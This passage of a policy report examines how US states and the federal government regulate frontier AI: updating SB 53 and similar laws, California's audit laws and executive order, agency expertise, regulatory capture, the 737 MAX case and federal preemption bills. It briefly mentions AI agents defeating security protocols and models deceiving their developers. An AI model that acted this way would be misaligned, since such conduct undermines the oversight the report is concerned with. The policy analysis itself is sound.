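The drawback is that unelected officials make decisions that legislators would otherwise make, and developers can sue if they think a rule goes beyond the statute. Utah limits the legislature's loss of control by having agency rules expire each year unless the legislature renews them. A part-time legislature could let an agency adjust the compute threshold between sessions on the same terms. It would then only have to review changes that specialists had already worked out.

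A law can also refer to standards that another organisation keeps up to date. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, so what they have to explain can change without a vote. But the state gives up control of the standards' content, which technology companies often help write. A developer could also comply with SB 53 by explaining that it incorporates very little.

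SB 53 is more careful about federal rules on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may accept them in place of the state's own only if they are substantially equivalent or stricter, and must withdraw its acceptance if that stops being true. The state thus benefits from federal updates without accepting a weaker rule. Private standards are harder to adopt this way because courts in some states object when a legislature adopts future versions.

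The quickest updates come from the companies. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. This is persuasive for rules on testing models for dangerous abilities, where a method written into a 2025 statute might already be useless. But a company can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can strengthen one, and these laws do not let the state require a particular safeguard.

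An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some companies to disclose their use of AI, was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators extended it to 2027 and narrowed its disclosure rule, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). Siegel Singh favours expiry dates because they make early rules easier to revise or retire.

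Expiry dates also give opponents an advantage, since the law ends if legislators do nothing. A state whose legislature meets every second year needs to choose the date carefully. If a Montana law expired in June 2028, legislators would have to decide by spring 2027, more than a year ahead, whether to renew it. SB 53 has no expiry date.

### California's attempts to strengthen SB 53

California does not appear to have amended SB 53 in 2026. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, while the Legislature was still in session, and both Senator Scott Wiener and OpenAI have since said the law needs strengthening. Legislators passed dozens of other AI and privacy bills on 31 August, the last day of the session, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

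Two of the bills that passed that year concern AI auditors. SB 813 creates a system for the state to recognise "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits after that. Newsom signed both on 9 September, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that California was creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing.

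Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. According to Moses, SB 813 lets a court treat an audit as relevant to a company's liability but not as conclusive, which gives companies some reason to get audited voluntarily. The two laws might be more useful to Illinois, which requires audits but has few qualified auditors.

Nine days later, Newsom took another route by issuing *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). The order cites several apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and cases of AI agents defeating security protocols. Newsom told state agencies to speed up the audit laws and recommend further changes, including a way to shut down dangerous models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that this revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

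The recommendations came out on 18 November, exactly two months after the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, in place of standards the companies set themselves;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
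- expand incident reporting;
- let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency;
- let the state cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Opinion on the shutdown power changed quickly. In an analysis that ran through June 2026, CSIS concluded that the idea had lost traction. Within five months, the governor who had vetoed the power recommended a version of it.

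The cap on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest proposal to turn into sound law. Taken literally, "without human input" would let a company avoid the cap by having an employee approve a single step. A workable definition would have to specify how much of the research an AI model may do, and someone outside the company would need a way to measure that share.

For now these are only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and a newly elected Legislature will decide what to do with them. A bill passed on the usual calendar would take effect on 1 January 2028, nearly 18 months after the Hugging Face attack. Although an executive order can produce expert advice quickly, it cannot change companies' statutory duties.

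### Which agencies supply the expertise

Whichever route a state chooses, it needs officials who understand frontier AI. Public documents reveal little about how many such officials California, New York and Illinois employ, or how much these states spend on them. Each agency's duties and its record on similar work are somewhat easier to judge.

In California, the Department of Technology advises on definitions, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General enforces the law. The Government Operations Agency will oversee auditors and must set the criteria for recognising verification organisations by 1 May 2027.

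The Department of Technology's record raises doubts. A 2023 law required it to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used. Its report, due in January 2025, found none. The department had gathered its information through two emails to agency officials. Siegel Singh calls the finding plainly wrong and gives examples of systems it missed, such as software that scores unemployment claims for likely fraud.

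Some of this may be due to how the department interpreted "high-risk", and counting state software differs from judging a compute threshold. But the department could have checked the answers against public information, and apparently did not. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions will also depend on information from people outside the department, many of whom have an interest in the result.

The Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so staff who are used to dealing with computer attacks may see them first. The office has also hired at least one specialist in AI policy, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53.

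The state competes with AI companies for experts, and two of the report's contributors have gone to such companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also helped lead California's expert working group, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has moved to OpenAI. These are only two people, but California probably cannot match what either company pays.

SB 53 provides no dedicated funding for any of this work. The law's section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, takes effect only if the Legislature funds it. The definitions review and the incident reports have no such condition, so the agencies must do that work even without extra money.

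New York has handled the funding problem better by making large frontier developers pay the new office's costs. If the office cost $3 million a year and six companies registered, each would pay an average of $500,000, or 0.1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. That should make the budget easier to defend in a bad year, but the office may still be unable to find the right people.

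The Department of Financial Services also has relevant experience from enforcing cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting certain incidents. Its staff should know how companies behave when they have to report incidents quickly, but this work doesn't teach them how to tell whether an AI model is deceiving its developer.

In Illinois, incident reports will go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, which has long employed nuclear safety specialists because Illinois has more power reactors than any other state. An emergency agency can evidently build technical expertise when it has a steady need for it. But for frontier AI, Illinois leaves much of the technical work to private auditors. The state therefore needs fewer specialists of its own, but its officials must still be able to recognise a poor audit.

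A part-time legislature could copy New York's funding method along with the rest of the law. The method might raise less money there, because a developer that already pays New York and Illinois could fight a third fee, and a small state has less bargaining power. Siegel Singh suggests cheaper ways to find staff, including hiring technologists who have lost federal jobs and using private money for fellowships.

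The sum Utah estimated for enforcing HB 286 would have paid for only one or two specialists. These specialists could read California's yearly recommendations and New York's new rules and tell legislators which were worth copying. But they would struggle to investigate an incident like the Medicare breach, and if one of them left for an AI company, the state could lose half its expertise.

<!-- Note to the editor: these facts come from general knowledge, not from the pages, and need a source: session and effective dates for Montana, North Dakota and Utah; California's December opening and September 2027 passage; interim committees; the agenda and outcome of Colorado's 2025 sessions; New York's 60-day comment period; Utah's yearly renewal of agency rules; court objections to adopting future private standards; the end of Newsom's term; New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules; the Illinois agency's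 nuclear safety staff. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from the state-of-AI summary. -->

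## Capture of federal agencies compared with influence on state legislatures

A state with one or two AI specialists would struggle to check what a frontier developer tells it. One remedy is to leave regulating frontier AI to the federal government, which can pay for more specialists and show them classified information. But federal agencies also rely on the industries they regulate, sometimes heavily. The federal government's AI testing centre lost two directors in 2026 and has stopped publishing its research.

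### The case for federal control

Some tests of an AI model require information classified under federal law. An evaluator may need it, for example, to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that state officials lack both this information and the technical expertise to regulate frontier models. Thierer, a fellow at R Street, wants Congress to block state rules on these models. Under his proposal, oversight would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and to NIST's AI testing centre.

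OpenAI's Chris Lehane also argues that testing takes "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate". He would combine federal testing with independent audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protections.

At the same hearing, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that the Constitution lets only the federal government regulate the development of frontier AI, even if Congress has not yet acted, because frontier AI affects national security and the whole economy (Frazier, 2025, *Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He also argued that a company cannot train a model 50 times to suit 50 states, so one state's rules on training would shape the model that everybody gets. People elsewhere would then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out.

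Frazier's practical point is a good objection to a law that changes how developers train their models. It has less force against the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require documents and reports, because a developer can comply with all three using the same model. Thierer's complaint about conflicting definitions is also weak, since the three laws use nearly the same definitions.

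The need for classified information is a stronger argument, but it supports federal testing more than federal control of everything else. Regulators can tell that a company has failed to publish a risk assessment without a security clearance. Federal agencies also may not already have the staff they need. Frazier does not claim that they do, and Thierer accepts that some may need more technical training or resources.

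### What counts as capture

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. They can do this because each company has much more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 million each and save 300 million people 33 cents each. The total cost and benefit are about equal, but each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone else would save enough to make writing a letter worthwhile.

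Stigler's data on capture came from the states, although people now associate capture mostly with federal agencies. He examined the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers had many trucks and where trucks posed less of a threat to the railways. He also studied how states license occupations. His evidence therefore gives no reason to think that state governments are immune to capture, but it doesn't compare them with the federal government.

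Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars had become too quick to see capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they reserve the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove this, a researcher has to:

- say what the public interest required;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
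- show that the industry intended the change and did enough to bring it about.

By this standard, New York's RAISE Act suggests capture but does not prove it. The text moved towards the companies' position, as lobbyists had asked. But people disagree about what the public interest required, it is unclear how much the lobbying influenced Governor Hochul, and one rewritten bill does not establish a consistent pattern.

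Carpenter and Moss also ask how severe the capture is. Regulation can favour an industry and still leave the public better off than no regulation would. That may well be true of the state AI laws, which are weaker than their sponsors wanted but still require companies to publish information they could otherwise have kept private.

### Why complex industries are hard to regulate

In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that when policy is complex, an industry can get its way without bribing or threatening its regulator. If only the industry's experts understand what a rule would do, the regulator has to rely on them, and the resulting policy moves towards what the industry prefers.

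A stripped-down version of the reasoning needs three quantities. Let σ be the typical error a regulator would make if it wrote a rule without understanding the technology. Let b be the distance between the outcome the regulator wants and the one the company wants. Let k be the chance that the regulator's own staff can work out what the rule would do. If large mistakes are disproportionately bad, so that costs grow with the square of the error, the regulator compares:

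expected cost of deciding alone = (1 − k) × σ²

cost of following the company's advice = b²

Suppose that σ is 10 and b is 6. A regulator with no expertise faces an expected loss of 100 if it decides alone and 36 if it follows the company, so it follows the company. If its staff can find the answer 70 percent of the time, the expected loss from deciding alone falls to 30, so it decides alone. But if the technology becomes more complex and σ doubles to 20, that loss rises to 120. The staff would then have to find the answer more than 91 percent of the time for the regulator to do better by deciding alone.

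This reasoning applies to legislatures as well as agencies. The federal government's main advantage is that it can afford a higher k, if it chooses to pay for one. Even then, hiring is difficult because most people who understand a complex industry already work for its companies or hope to.

The model also fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's definition, because a regulator that defers out of ignorance may produce the rule the industry would have written even if the industry does nothing improper. In that case, more technical staff would help, as would a law requiring companies to share what they know. More money for lobbying rules or ethics enforcement would not help much.

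### Business influence on federal rules

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and answer the important ones before making the rule final. This leaves a record that researchers can measure.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared what commenters asked for with how agencies changed their rules, using nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses and their associations sent about 57 percent of the comments, and public interest groups sent about 6 percent. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business wanted, especially when business sent a larger share of the comments. The study found no similar response to other groups.

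The rules in the study were mostly obscure and attracted few comments, whereas a rule on frontier AI would get far more attention. Business commenters may also have been right some of the time, since companies often know best when a requirement is impractical. The study shows that businesses influenced the rules, which is only part of what Carpenter and Moss require to establish capture.

Much of the influence comes before the public comment period. For *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a proposal, it had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry also supplied about 81 percent of the later comments, and public interest groups about 4 percent.

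The EPA had a good reason for many of these contacts. The law required it to base its standards on what the cleanest existing plants already achieved, and the companies had the data. A frontier AI regulator would have the same need, because the company that made a model has the best information about its abilities and safeguards. A regulator that refused to talk to developers would write worse rules. But for a typical air-toxics rule, nobody from the other side took part in these discussions while the EPA was deciding what to propose.

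A state legislature can hear from many people and still give the industry much of what it wants. Nearly all the letters New York's legislators received about the RAISE Act supported it, and the governor rewrote it anyway. Counting letters or comments is therefore a poor way to compare state legislatures with federal agencies. Who is present when officials settle the wording matters more, and in both cases officials usually do this in private.

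### The Boeing 737 MAX

One of the clearest recent failures of a federal agency that relied on a company happened in aviation, even though aviation regulation is much better funded than AI regulation and has decades of experience and strict legal powers.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that new aircraft designs are safe, but it has too few engineers to do all the checking, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of it on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA began by delegating 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

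Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. After false sensor readings activated the software, one 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Part of this looks like capture in the strict sense. The public interest was obvious, yet the FAA delegated more and more of the work. Aircraft manufacturers had lobbied Congress for greater delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed.

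But the FAA's position also fits McCarty's model. The agency had fewer experts than the company, the aircraft was complex, and a software change left the agency's understanding outdated. Even officials determined to be strict might have missed the danger.

Independent AI audits, such as those Illinois will require, avoid one weakness of the FAA's system because the auditor cannot be an employee of the developer. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and controls most of the evidence, a weakness the FAA's system also has.

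### What experts expect in AI

There is not yet enough binding AI regulation to measure capture as the Yackees did. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) instead asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or too much emphasis on some goals over others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
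|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures reflect the opinions of only 17 people, so they don't show how common each channel is. But all of the channels also operate at the state level. A company that funds research or shapes press coverage influences both a legislator in Montana and an official in Washington. Agenda-setting may be especially effective in a part-time legislature, where members have less time to look for problems that nobody has brought to them.

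### The federal AI testing centre

The body that Thierer and Lehane want to strengthen began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates models' abilities and safety but cannot fine developers or give them orders, so it is not a regulator in Stigler's sense.

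The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is 48 times what Utah expected to spend each year enforcing HB 286, but still very little for the job. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

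It has also had trouble keeping a director:

- In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher, left within a week of taking the job. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) describes his departure as an ousting.
- His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead the centre temporarily.
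- In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed from The Information.

In November the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

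Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the changes was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. Political control differs from capture unless the industry is behind it, and there is no public evidence that a company asked for these changes. But either could leave state legislators without independent test results.

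A more basic difficulty is that the centre's access to models is voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let the centre test major new models before and after release. The June 2026 executive order extended voluntary testing, and in September President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

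Because the centre tests by invitation, it has a reason to be careful about offending the developers that invite it. I am only inferring this from its incentives, and I know of no case in which it softened a finding to keep its access.

In September 2025 the centre published a critical evaluation of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released the weights publicly, so the centre could download and test the models without anyone's permission. But the weights of most leading American models are not public, and a larger budget would not change that. In McCarty's terms, hiring experts raises k only if they can examine the model.

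### Federal bills and preemption

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The bills that matter most for the states contain preemption clauses, which would displace state law on the same subject.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered subjects such as workforce development and cybersecurity.

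The sponsors then spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption clause, according to a Trahan release reproduced by Capitol Releases. They introduced the frontier AI part separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promised a "uniform national standard" in place of a patchwork of state rules.

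The bill borrows a good deal from the states, including the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act* summarises the main differences:

- Coverage depends on spending as well as revenue. To count as large, a developer must have spent $1 billion or more on developing AI over the previous three years and earned over $50 million in that time.
- Large developers need a yearly audit. The very largest also need an assessment every six months by an organisation that the federal government has licensed.
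- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying.

The spending test partly closes a gap in the state laws, which impose few duties on a company that spends billions on training but sells almost nothing. A company with less than $50 million in revenue would still be exempt. The compute threshold has the same weakness as in the state laws. The emergency power goes well beyond anything in the three state laws, although a developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

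In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk. By PRIA's account, this ban covers transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set conditions for what they buy. The law would set a ceiling on developers' catastrophic-risk duties, since states could not add to them, though PRIA calls it a national "floor".

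The effect on the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have is less clear. The word "new" might exempt them. But one supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready, which suggests that existing laws are at risk. Developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, so if the state laws lapsed on the first day, developers could have no binding duty to publish anything for most of that year.

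The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill, which would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. It would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

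The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

### Congress is short of experts too

Congress is the benchmark for Squire's index, but a state legislature that matched it would not necessarily have enough people who understand AI.

Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, where scientists and other specialists wrote reports on technical subjects for congressional committees. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, rebuilt some of this capacity with a science and technology team founded in 2019. Fellowships supply a few more specialists, as they do in California.

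Congress also depends on a few well-informed members, much as New York's legislature depended on Alex Bores. One is Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. A federal bill that relies on one member's knowledge is as fragile as a state bill that does, though Congress can ask federal scientists to check a definition.

The shortage affects oversight as well as drafting. Congressional staff would need some technical knowledge to notice if the testing centre was too lenient with an AI company, and they would have less information than before because the centre has stopped publishing.

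### Comparing the two venues

| | State legislatures | A federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Companies, advocacy groups, other states' laws and occasional expert panels | Companies, classified intelligence and the agency's own tests, if it can get access |
| Money | Lobbying and campaign donations, which go further in a small state | No campaigns of its own, but politicians who take donations control its budget and leadership |
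| Movement of staff | Part-time members keep other jobs while in office; advisers can leave for AI companies | Specialists often come from AI companies and may return, subject to federal ethics rules |
| Visibility | Public votes and hearings, but much private bargaining over text | Public comments on proposed rules, but much private contact beforehand |
| Bodies to influence | Up to 50 legislatures and their governors | One agency, plus the White House and Congress |
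| Ease of correction | Up to 14 to 29 months by statute in four states; potentially months by agency rule in New York | Often a year or more for a rule, then possible lawsuits; longer if Congress must act |

The main risk that federal agencies and state legislatures share is dependence on companies for information. A federal agency could reduce this risk with expert staff and a legal right to examine models, but it currently has a small budget and relies on voluntary access. Until that changes, the federal advantage in expertise is mostly potential. A state could also require access by law, but it would have more trouble hiring people able to examine the models.

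Unlike state legislators, federal agency officials don't need to raise campaign money, which helps protect them from industry influence. But Congress can cut the budget of an agency that angers a powerful industry, and the White House can replace its director. The AI industry's super PACs have spent far more on congressional races than on state races, and one of their main aims is a federal law that overrides state AI laws.

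Part-time legislators have a conflict of interest that federal officials mostly avoid. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and temporarily restricts what senior officials may do after they leave. A part-time legislator is expected to have another employer. Doug Fiefia's years at Google helped him write a detailed bill. But in many states, a legislator who still worked for an AI company could vote on that company's duties, though they might have to disclose the connection first.

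The number of rule-making bodies matters most for disclosure rules. One strict state can be enough, because anyone in the country can read what a developer publishes there. Suppose the industry has an even chance of weakening any one law. If three states decide independently, the chance that it weakens all three is one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), compared with one in two for a single federal law.

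The states do not decide independently. They copy one another's text, and OpenAI's "reverse federalism" encourages them to. But Illinois kept its audits after California and New York had dropped theirs, so having several legislatures is still an advantage. Thierer would see having several legislatures as a problem, because the strictest state has a good chance of setting rules for everyone.

Federal agencies and state legislatures are hardest to compare on how easily they can correct a bad rule. A federal agency can revise a rule without waiting for a legislature such as Montana's to meet, and the revision would apply nationwide. But agencies can change only what Congress lets them change, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress wrote a poor definition of a critical safety incident and preempted state law, every state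 would be stuck with it until Congress acted.

The 737 MAX groundings suggest that a second authority can be valuable even when the first has more expertise. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA, which knew the aircraft best and had worked most closely with Boeing, waited until 13 March. States have no comparable power over AI models, but a state that requires incident reports could learn of a danger that a federal agency had missed or kept quiet about.

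<!-- Note to the editor: one sentence in "The federal AI testing centre" slips into the first person; "I know of no case in which the centre softened a finding" should read "there is no public evidence that the centre has softened a finding". These works and facts come from general knowledge, not from the pages, and need a source: Stigler; Carpenter and Moss; McCarty (the formula is a simplified illustration, not his own notation); Yackee and Yackee; Wagner, Barnes and Peters; Wei and colleagues; all figures and dates on the 737 MAX; the centre's origin, 2024 agreements and DeepSeek evaluation; Burns's time at OpenAI; the Office of Technology Assessment and the GAO team; Obernolte's background; federal ethics rules; the 2024 change in judicial deference; the end date of the current Congress. The pages gave no staff count for the testing centre. -->
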